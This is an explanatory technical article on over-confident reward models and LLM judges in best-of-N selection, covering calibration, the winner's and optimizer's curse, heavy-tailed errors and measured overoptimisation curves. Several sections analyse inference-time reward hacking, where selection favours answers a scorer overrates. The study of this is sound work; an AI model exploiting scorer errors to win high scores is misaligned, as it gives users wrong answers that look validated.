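# Over-confident reward models and LLM judges in best-of-N selection

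## Reward models, LLM judges, best-of-N and calibration

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how good people would find the answer. Developers build reward models because a language model can write far more answers than people have time to read. An LLM judge serves the same purpose, but it is a general-purpose language model that scores or compares answers by following written grading instructions. The language model that wrote the answers is called the policy, and its answers to one prompt are called candidates.

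Either kind of scorer can be used for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N candidates and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The score is a proxy for true quality, such as whether the code runs, the fact is right, or the advice helps. How far anyone can trust the winner depends on how the scores differ from true quality, and judging that requires knowing what the scores mean.

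### Training on pairs

The usual training data are pairs. A person, or sometimes another language model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers then take a pretrained language model, attach a small linear layer that yields a single number, and adjust the weights so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. The link from scores to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

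$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers, A and B, to one prompt, and the function $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss for a training pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, so the procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

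That formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score on one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. Training therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, and that level can drift from prompt to prompt. If an answer about cricket scores 6 and an answer about tax law scores 2, the cricket answer isn't necessarily better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for putting error bars on reward scores, adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero. Without it, several models trained side by side can settle at different levels, and the difference can be mistaken for uncertainty.

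(Outcome reward models are an exception. Their training data label single answers as correct or incorrect, and their output is a probability of correctness, which does have a meaning across prompts if it is accurate.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only score differences matter, and annotators have no individual effects. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, no single score can represent both groups, and the predicted probability that a short answer beats a long one should be 50%.

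Suppose two answers have scores 4 and 1. The gap is 3, and $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, so the reward model predicts a 95% chance that people prefer the first answer. If people prefer the higher-scoring answer in only 75% of a large sample of pairs with that gap, the model is over-confident by 20 percentage points. A gap of about 1.1 would have matched the observed rate, since $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75.

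The training loss penalizes this over-confidence. On pairs where the model is right 75% of the time, a gap of 1.1 gives an average loss of 0.56. A gap of 3 gives 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 the model would get by scoring both answers in every pair equally. A reward model that is this over-confident in use has probably been given answers unlike its training pairs, or has fitted those pairs too closely.

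The answer with score 4 would still beat the answer with score 1 if the gap between them were 1.1 instead of 3. Sun (2024) argued in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order for later optimisation. Order is almost all that matters in best-of-N, because it keeps only the highest-scoring answer.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

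An LLM can act as a judge with just a prompt and no preference training. One widely copied prompt, reproduced in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tells the model to judge two answers impartially, ignore their length and order, explain its judgment briefly, and end with a letter indicating the winner or a tie.

Judging comes in three formats. In pointwise judging, the model scores each answer alone, for example from 1 to 9. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers in one prompt and picks the better one or scores each. In listwise judging, it ranks many answers at once. With eight candidates, pointwise judging takes 8 calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair runs in both orders. Running both orders is sensible because judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) run both orders in all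 their pairwise tests in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

There are several ways to get a number out of such a judge, and they can disagree.

The simplest score to take from an LLM judge is the digit written in its reply, but this score is coarse. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known preferences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave both answers the same written score on a nine-point scale in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%.

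The judge writes a single digit, but it assigns a probability to every digit it could have written. Averaging the digits, weighted by these probabilities, gives a finer score. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for one answer, and 90% on a 7 and 10% on a 6 for another. Both get a written 7, but their weighted scores are 7.4 and 6.9. Among pairs with tied written scores, the weighted score picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the extra decimals were informative. Asking the judge to reason before scoring shrinks this benefit, because the reasoning largely determines the digit before the model writes it. For GPT-4o, reasoning first reduced the average spread of the score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

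For a pairwise verdict, the equivalent is the probability of the verdict token, the letter A or B. If the model's raw outputs for the two letters are $l_A$ and $l_B$, the probability of A is $\sigma(l_A-l_B)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with token outputs in place of scores. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, and that those available exceed 0.999 when the judge replies in a structured format such as JSON. Probabilities that are nearly always this high are little help in telling safe verdicts from doubtful ones.

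A third readout is a stated probability. The prompt asks the judge for a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, and the judge writes a figure such as "85%". This works with any model, but the written figure need not match the token probabilities.

The last is repeated sampling. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran each comparison ten times at temperature 0.7 (temperature sets how random the choice of words is), took the majority verdict and used its share of the ten runs as the confidence. By the sampling formula in Roitman (2026), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimating a share to within 10 points takes 97 runs in the worst case, and ten runs leave a margin of about 31 points. A more basic limit is that repetition measures how consistent the judge is, so a judge that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 100%.

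### Best-of-N in steps

The procedure itself is short.

1. Sample N answers to one prompt from the policy, with the temperature above zero so that the answers differ.
2. Score each answer with the reward model or LLM judge, giving $r_1, \dots, r_N$.
3. Keep the answer with the highest score, $\arg\max_j r_j$, and discard the rest.

If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-N selects the first. A pairwise judge needs an extra rule, such as counting wins, to select an answer from its comparisons.

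Developers use best-of-N for reranking at inference and for rejection sampling. In reranking, the user receives the top-scoring answer and the policy's weights stay unchanged. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, spending more computation on each query. In rejection sampling, developers collect the top-scoring answers and fine-tune the policy on them. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and kept one per prompt for training, discarding 63,488 of the 65,536 answers scored. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used only rejection sampling in its early rounds of training on human feedback, then added reinforcement learning on top. A bad pick at inference spoils one reply, but in rejection sampling the policy is trained to imitate it.

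Some rejection sampling pipelines also misuse Bradley–Terry scores by keeping the highest-scoring answers across all prompts instead of the best answer to each. In a worked example in Lambert's textbook with five prompts and four answers each, this rule takes two answers to the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores 0.6. Adding 0.3 to every score on the fifth prompt would change no predicted preference, but it would raise that best answer to 0.9 and put it in the training set. The selection therefore depends on each prompt's score offset, which training leaves arbitrary. Keeping one winner per prompt avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking within each prompt.

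In both uses, the candidate with the highest score is selected, so one that the judge overrates is more likely to be selected than one it scores correctly.

### Calibration on ten verdicts

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It is over-confident if fewer are correct and under-confident if more are. The made-up record below lists ten pairwise verdicts with the judge's confidence in each. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

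| Verdict | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 95% | wrong | 0.9025 |
| 5 | 75% | right | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 75% | right | 0.0625 |
| 7 | 75% | wrong | 0.5625 |
| 8 | 75% | wrong | 0.5625 |
| 9 | 55% | right | 0.2025 |
| 10 | 55% | wrong | 0.3025 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

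$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

At 95% confidence, the judge was right 75% of the time, a gap of 20 points. At both 75% and 55% confidence, it was right 50% of the time, leaving gaps of 25 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the judgments gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 19 points.

A reliability diagram shows the same bins as a picture, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. These three points, at (95, 75), (75, 50) and (55, 50), all lie below it, which is the mark of over-confidence. (Reward-model papers sometimes list each pair twice, once in each order, so that a 95% preference for A also counts as a 5% preference for B. Over-confidence then shows up below the diagonal on the right half of the diagram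 and above it on the left.)

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.27 here, and lower is better. A judge that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. This judge scores worse than that even though it picks the better answer six times in ten. Verdict 4 alone contributes a third of the total. If the judge had given the same verdicts with confidences of 75%, 50% and 50% for the three groups, its Brier score would have been 0.225 and its ECE zero.

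ECE does not measure how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, but the Brier score partly does. A judge that gave 60% confidence to all ten of these verdicts would have an ECE of zero, since six of the ten are right, but its confidence would not help find the four mistakes. For that reason, its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the 0.225 above.

Ten verdicts are also far too few to show that a judge is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated judge that gives four verdicts at 95% confidence will get at least one wrong about 19% of the time, so the result in the top bin here could easily be bad luck. Real tests need many more verdicts in each bin.

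### What people mean by an over-confident judge

People use "over-confident" for at least three faults, and they do different damage in best-of-N.

Calling a judge over-confident sometimes means that it gave a bad answer too high a score, such as 9 out of 10 for a proof with a hole in it. Overrating is a clearer word for this, and it can directly change which answer is picked. Suppose the one correct candidate scores 4 and the three wrong ones score 1, 0 and −1. If the judge overrates one wrong candidate and gives it a 5, that candidate wins. If the judge instead raises all four scores by the same amount, the ranking and the pick stay the same.

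A second meaning of over-confidence is a preference that is too extreme, like the 95% that should have been 75%. Dividing the scores 4, 1, 0 and −1 by 2.7 makes every predicted preference milder, but the same candidate wins. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for a version of this fault with questions that have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score both "red" and "green" well above any wrong answer, without a large gap between the two. A large gap between right answers does little harm in best-of-N, since either answer would do. It does more harm when the score serves as a training reward, because the policy then learns to favour one correct answer over others just as good. It also matters when someone averages the scores of two reward models, since the one with the wider gaps dominates the average.

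In the last sense, an over-confident judge states more confidence than its accuracy supports. For example, it picks A with 95% confidence but is right only 75% of the time when it states that level. Tian and colleagues use the word this way, and they found this problem in most of the 14 judges they tested. Lowering the stated confidence to 75% doesn't change the verdict, but it does affect whatever depends on that number. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes systems that settle easy cases with a cheap judge and send uncertain ones to an expensive judge or a human reviewer. Overstated confidence keeps wrong verdicts from getting that second review.

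A brittle judge changes its score a lot when the text changes in ways that don't affect its quality, such as a typo, a paraphrase or a swap in the order of two answers. A brittle judge can still be calibrated. If the verdicts it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time over a large test set, it passes the calibration test, even if rewording either answer would flip many of those verdicts. Testing calibration requires verdicts with known right answers, while testing brittleness requires only an answer and a reworded copy of it. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, a common way to get steadier ratings, makes scores for identical text more consistent but doesn't make the judge less sensitive to rewording.

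Brittleness matters for best-of-N because some candidates are rewordings of each other. Sixteen answers to one question may contain only three or four different solutions, each phrased several ways. If rewording an answer can change its score by more than the gap between a right and a wrong solution, best-of-N may select a wrong answer that the judge overrated because of its wording.

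## Why taking the highest of N scores selects the judge's mistakes

A candidate can get the highest of N scores because it is good, because the judge overrated it, or both. Overrating a candidate makes it more likely to win, so winners' scores are too high on average even if the judge's errors average zero over all candidates. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth and so overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the name to best-of-N. Depending on how the errors are distributed, the winner can be a good answer with an inflated score, or it can be worse than a random candidate.

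### Errors of one size

A candidate's score is its quality plus the judge's error, S = Q + E. Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This judge is unbiased, since its scores are right on average for answers of any given quality.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. Quality and error together give the scores a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages √2 × 1.77 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, or 1.25.

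| N | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Quality rises all the way down the table, so more samples always help with this judge, but the gains shrink. It takes about 100 candidates to match the quality a perfect judge would get from 16. At every N, the judge achieves 71% of the possible gain over a random choice, a share called its recovery.

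With other spreads, where $m_N$ is the average highest of N standard normal draws, the formulas are

$$\text{winner's score} = m_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{winner's quality} = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

Doubling the standard deviation of the judge's error to 2 raises the winning score at N = 16 from 2.50 to 3.95 but lowers the winner's quality from 1.25 to 0.79, so a high winning score is not evidence of a good judge. Recovery also drops when the candidates are closer in quality. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for quality and 1 for error, recovery is 45%.

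### Rare answers with undeserved top scores

Normally distributed errors do fairly little harm, because very large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that 1% of the policy's answers are wrong but score higher than any right answer, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the judge overvalues. Best-of-N then selects a wrong answer whenever at least one of these is among the N candidates. The probability of this is $1-0.99^N$, which is 4% at N = 4, 15% at N = 16 and 63% at N = 100.

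To see what this does to accuracy, let 30% of the policy's answers be right and the remaining 69% be wrong in ordinary ways that the judge always catches. Best-of-N then returns a right answer whenever the draw contains at least one right answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

$$0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

The winner is right 30% of the time at N = 1, 73% at N = 4, 88% at N = 10 (the peak), 85% at N = 16 and 37% at N = 100. From N = 120 on, the winner is right less often than a single answer picked at random.

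On a test made of pairs, one right answer and one wrong answer each, this judge would score 98.6%, because it scores only 1 in 70 of the wrong answers above the right one. These rare errors barely lower its pairwise accuracy, but best-of-N takes the highest score among 100 candidates, so a single such error can decide which answer is selected.

The result depends on two details of the example. First, the overrated answers score above the right ones. If they tied instead, and best-of-N broke ties at random, the winner would be right about 97% of the time at large N, since right answers outnumber overrated ones by 30 to 1. Second, every prompt has the same 1% rate of overrated answers. If the overrated answers all came from a tenth of the prompts, where they made up 10% of the answers, the share of draws containing one would be 8% at N = 16 and would never exceed 10%. The average rate over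 the whole test set is 1% whether the overrated answers are spread evenly or concentrated this way, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### Scores that deserve different amounts of trust

Over-confidence enters when the judge's scores are more reliable for some candidates than for others and the selection rule ignores the difference. Suppose one candidate scores 3.0, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and another scores 2.0, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The policy's answers to this prompt have standard normal quality, as before. The expected quality of a candidate given its score, called the posterior mean, is then

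$$E[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma_E^2}$$

The expected true quality is 3/5 = 0.6 for the candidate that scored 3.0 and 2/1.25 = 1.6 for the one that scored 2.0. Best-of-N on the raw scores picks the first candidate, although the second has an 84% chance of being the better answer.

If both errors had a standard deviation of 1, the posterior means would be 1.5 and 1.0 and the order would stay the same. The pick changes here because the less reliable score shrinks more.

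How much to lower the doubtful score also depends on the prompt. The formula above pulls scores towards zero because zero is the average quality in the example. If the average quality of the policy's answers to this prompt were above 1.67, the candidate with the doubtful 3.0 would be the better choice.

A reward model may be more reliable on some answers than on others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that a reward model can be a reasonable guide on typical answers but a poor one on answers unlike its training data, and that a larger N brings in more of these unusual answers. Best-of-N favours candidates with unreliable scores even when they are no better. If sixteen candidates are equally good, but the errors in their scores have standard deviation 2 for eight of them and 0.5 for the other eight, one of the first eight wins about 97% of the time.

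### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts faced the same problem when they ranked projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and chooses the project with the highest one should expect disappointment. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

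Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* fixed an error in their simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the published 0.22, even though the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When they are two units apart, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

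The winning estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. Because that option's estimate is right on average, the winning estimate averages at least the best true value, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that. The winning estimate is therefore never too low on average, and it is too high on average whenever errors sometimes change the choice.

Estimates that are true posterior means escape this. Let $V_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and let $m_i = E[V_i \mid \text{all the scores}]$. Once the scores are in, the rule "choose the highest $m_i$" picks a definite option $i^*$, and that option's expected value is $m_{i^*}$ by definition. So

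$$E[V_{i^*} - m_{i^*}] = 0$$

Choosing the highest $m_i$ adds no bias because each $m_i$ already accounts for every score that influenced the choice. The judge in the first example was unbiased in a different sense, because its scores for answers of a given quality averaged to that quality. A user instead needs to know the average quality of answers that received a given score. In that example, halving the winning score of 2.50 gives 1.25, the winner's actual expected quality.

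Individual winners will still turn out worse than estimated about as often as they turn out better. The result also holds only if the assumed distributions of quality and error are correct. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustment of the estimates as "disciplined skepticism", but an analyst who starts out too optimistic about the options will still overestimate the winner.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. In his decision tree, chance determines the situation, the chooser takes the option that looks best there, and an analyst averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree. A team makes the same mistake when it reports the average winning score over its prompts as the quality of its system. When the errors are all of one size, the picks are as good as the scores allow and only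 the reported quality is wrong, but in the example with scores of 3.0 and 2.0, the pick is wrong too.

### Where the winners come from

Scores from different judges become comparable when each is replaced by its percentile $u$, the share of the policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of N candidates, its density is

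$$p_N(u) = N u^{N-1}$$

which piles up near 1 as N grows. The winner's average percentile is N/(N + 1), or about the 94th at N = 16 and the 99th at N = 100. The share of winners from the top 1% of the policy's answers is $1-0.99^N$, the same expression as in the example of rare errors. At N = 100, then, 63% of winners come from the top 1%, and a judge that is unreliable there is unreliable on most of the answers it selects.

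The same density tells how far best-of-N moves the output away from the policy's own habits. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For scores without ties,

$$D_{KL} = \int_0^1 p_N(u)\ln p_N(u)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives a divergence of 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Since the density never exceeds N, best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the policy. An overrated answer that the policy writes once in a million tries will hardly ever win at N = 16, but one that it writes once in a hundred can win often enough to matter. Even a small divergence doesn't guarantee quality. In the example with 1% overrated answers, accuracy falls from 88% to 37% as the divergence rises from 1.4 to 3.6.

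### When more samples make the winner worse

Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$. The winner's expected quality is $f(N)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$, and how it changes with $N$ depends on the shape of $q$. Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about this curve, under three conditions, for a general family of selection rules with one adjustable setting, which is $N$ in best-of-N.

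- Raising the setting always shifts probability from lower scores towards higher ones. For best-of-N, this means that the ratio of the densities for a larger and a smaller N increases with $u$, which it does. (The formal condition is strict total positivity of order 2.)
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting is continuous and increases with $u$. For best-of-N, it is $1/N + \ln u$.
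- True quality is bounded and non-negative.

Expected true quality therefore either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Under some smoothness assumptions, the slope of quality at the two ends of the score range determines which of four regimes applies.

| Regime | As scores rise from the very bottom, quality | As scores approach the very top, quality | As the setting increases, the winner's quality |
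|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises or stays level | rises or stays level | improves |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | improves, then declines |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | declines, then improves |
| Immediate decline | falls or stays level | falls or stays level | declines |

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" doesn't imply that quality must fall. It allows quality to keep improving as N grows, which is the result to expect whenever higher-scoring answers are better on average, all the way to the highest scores. This condition holds when errors are of one size. The turning point may also lie at an N too large to use in practice, or below N = 1, in which case selection does harm from the second candidate on.

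The condition on true quality is also too loose as stated. Suppose answers are right if their score percentile lies between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.9 and 0.999, and wrong otherwise. True quality is bounded and non-negative, but the winner is right with probability $0.5^N + 0.999^N - 0.9^N$, which has two turning points. It is 0.60 at N = 1, 0.39 at N = 3, 0.95 at N = 50 and 0.37 at N = 1,000. The claim of a single peak holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The example with 1% overrated answers meets that condition, since quality goes up at the 69th percentile and down at the 99th. Without that condition, anyone who raises N until quality drops can miss the best N, because quality may rise again.

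### Heavy-tailed error

Selection can also lose its benefit when errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error, and examines how the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Best-of-N is a slightly different rule, but the score needed to win also rises with N.

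The effect of selection on average quality depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail thins out more slowly than any exponential. If the errors meet a slightly stronger version of that condition and quality has a much thinner tail, then as the threshold goes to infinity, average quality returns to the policy's average without selection. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

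If an answer's score is its quality plus the judge's error, and both are standard normal, a score of 10 is most likely to be about 5 of each, because two large values are more likely than one very large one. If the error instead has a heavy tail and exceeds $x$ with a probability of about $1/x^3$, an error of 10 or more occurs about once in a thousand answers, while a quality of 5 or more still occurs only about once in 3.5 million. Nearly every answer that scores 10 then has ordinary quality and a very large error.

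Independent heavy-tailed error therefore makes the extra samples useless, but it doesn't make the selected answer worse on average than a random candidate. The selected answer is worse only when the overrated answers are worse than average, as in the example where they are all wrong.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha, produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores mostly looked close to normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because it covers only two older models and the distribution of errors has to be inferred from the distribution of scores. An LLM judge that scores from 1 to 9 can't make an unbounded error,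 but it can still give a 9 to a wrong answer and an 8 to a right one.

Thin tails help only if the error is independent of quality, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, quality is standard normal, and the judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly right. For mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, its errors are normal with a larger spread than quality itself. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have thin tails. Yet almost all the answers that score above a high enough threshold are mediocre ones with large positive errors, because very large errors are more common than equally high quality. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which is incorrect, but with either value average quality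 stops growing.) This is the same problem as with the scores 3.0 and 2.0, with reliability that varies with quality.

### Measured curves

The best-known evidence of a rise and fall comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to grade thousands of winners would cost too much, so this kind of experiment uses a fixed "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the pairs used to train smaller proxy models, then grades the answers those proxies select. Gao and colleagues found that selecting harder on the proxy score first raised the gold score and then lowered it, which they called over-optimisation. The design makes true quality cheap to measure, but only by defining it as another model's score.

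Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small Pythia proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, and in several of these noisy runs the gold score peaked and then fell.

Yu and colleagues avoided a gold model by using questions with checkable answers. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used an OpenAssistant reward model to choose among them.

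| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The highest accuracy across values of N is the maximum of several noisy measurements, so the optimizer's curse inflates it slightly. That inflation can't explain a drop of nearly 8 points on GSM8K, where the 95% interval around the peak is 1.2 points either way, let alone the collapse on BigBench-Hard. But the results come from one small policy and mainly one reward model, so they show that over-optimisation can be severe, not how common it is.

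If errors were thin-tailed and independent of quality, none of these curves should have turned down. Kwa and colleagues suggest that Gao's results conflict with their theory because the errors depend on quality, since the features that earn an answer an inflated score may also make it worse. They add that better search might still find heavy tails, or that the reward models in Gao's experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open models don't.

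### A judge with its own target

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a model in which error and quality depend on each other in a simple way. The task is to estimate a number. The policy's answers are normally distributed around its own guess, and the judge gives higher scores to answers closer to the judge's guess, which may differ from the truth. The loss is the squared distance between the selected answer and the truth.

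With unlimited samples, best-of-N in this model returns the judge's guess, whatever the truth is. Suppose the truth is 0, the policy's answers centre on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's guess is +1. A single answer has an average squared error of 2.0. Best-of-N lowers that to 0.43 at N = 6, because the judge pulls the selection from −1 towards +1, and the truth lies between them. As N grows further, the selection overshoots the truth and the error rises to 0.61 at N = 16 and 0.91 at N = 64, approaching 1.0. With a perfect judge, the error at N = 16 would be about 0.03.

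Error can keep falling as N grows even when the judge is wrong. If the judge's guess were −0.5, between the policy's centre and the truth, the error would fall with every added sample, towards 0.25. Halder and Pehlevan find more generally that this happens when the judge's target is close enough to the truth, and that a finite best N appears when the two are far enough apart. Their formula for the best N applies to a softer rule, which picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/T}$, and only when the temperature $T$ is high. The formula doesn't hold for ordinary best-of-N, which is the same rule at $T = 0$.

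Halder and Pehlevan also tested the idea on GSM8K, with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples when Mistral-7B-Instruct judged the answers with a simple prompt. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a much stronger scorer that checked each step of the reasoning, best-of-N error fell almost steadily as N grew. They describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative.

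Even with the strong scorer, error fell slowly as $N$ grew. Halder and Pehlevan's 2026 conference slides for *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* report that it shrank roughly as $N^{-0.187}$ for the Llama model and $N^{-0.063}$ for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. At those rates, halving the error takes about 40 times as many samples for the Llama model and about 60,000 times as many for the DeepSeek model.

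The slides also give conditions that don't depend on normal distributions or numerical answers. Mild selection helps when score and loss have negative covariance among answers to the same prompt, meaning that higher scores tend to go with lower loss. Stronger selection becomes risky when the answers with higher loss also have the scores furthest from the average, in either direction. Both can be true of the same judge, and then a few samples improve the result but many can make it worse. Checking either condition requires several candidates of known quality per prompt, which a test made of single pairs doesn't provide.

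## Choosing a reward model with tests that offer several candidates

People who need a reward model usually start from a public benchmark. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), has 2,985 pairs of answers, and a model passes a pair if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. A judge with a high pass rate on pairs can still select badly in best-of-N, as the example of rare overrated answers showed. Newer benchmarks are closer to best-of-N selection because they set one right answer against several wrong ones.

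### What three wrong answers add

A judge that scores at random passes half the items when each has one wrong answer and a quarter when each has three, so using three leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. It also makes each item harder to pass, because the judge fails if it rates even one wrong answer above the correct one, however well it scores the other two.

Suppose a reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 90%. If its three comparisons on each item were independent, it would pass 0.9³ = 73% of the items. But the comparisons can't be independent, because all three use the right answer's score. When a judge underrates the right answer, it tends to get several comparisons wrong on the same item, so its errors fall on fewer items. A random judge, for example, passes 25% of the items, while it would pass only 0.5³ = 12.5% if the comparisons were independent.

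In a hundred items with three comparisons each, a judge with 90% pairwise accuracy gets 30 of the 300 comparisons wrong. It passes as few as 70% of the items if each error falls on a different item, and as many as 90% if the errors fall three to an item. The 73% pass rate calculated by assuming independent errors is therefore close to the worst case.

A simple model gives a more realistic figure. In this model, all wrong answers are equally bad, the right answer is better by a fixed amount, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance.

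| Accuracy on pairs | One right in four, if comparisons were independent | One right in four, normal errors | One right in sixteen, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% | 32% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 88% | 70% |

The extra wrong answers also make good models easier to tell apart. Judges with 90% and 95% accuracy on pairs are 5 points apart in the first column and 10 points apart in the third. On 1,000 items, the gap is 4.3 standard errors with pairs and 6.0 with four candidates.

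A test with four candidates can still miss a large drop in accuracy at higher N. The judge in the earlier example, which overrated 1 wrong answer in 70, passes 98.6% of pairs and would pass 95.8% of four-candidate items, but its accuracy falls to 37% at N = 100.

### From RewardMATH to RewardBench 2

Three benchmarks from 2024, including RewardMATH and RMB, already offered more than two candidates per prompt. RewardMATH, by Kim and colleagues, covers only mathematics. RMB, by Zhou and colleagues, uses prompts from real chatbot conversations and uses an LLM judge to determine which answers are better, so a high score means agreement with that judge.

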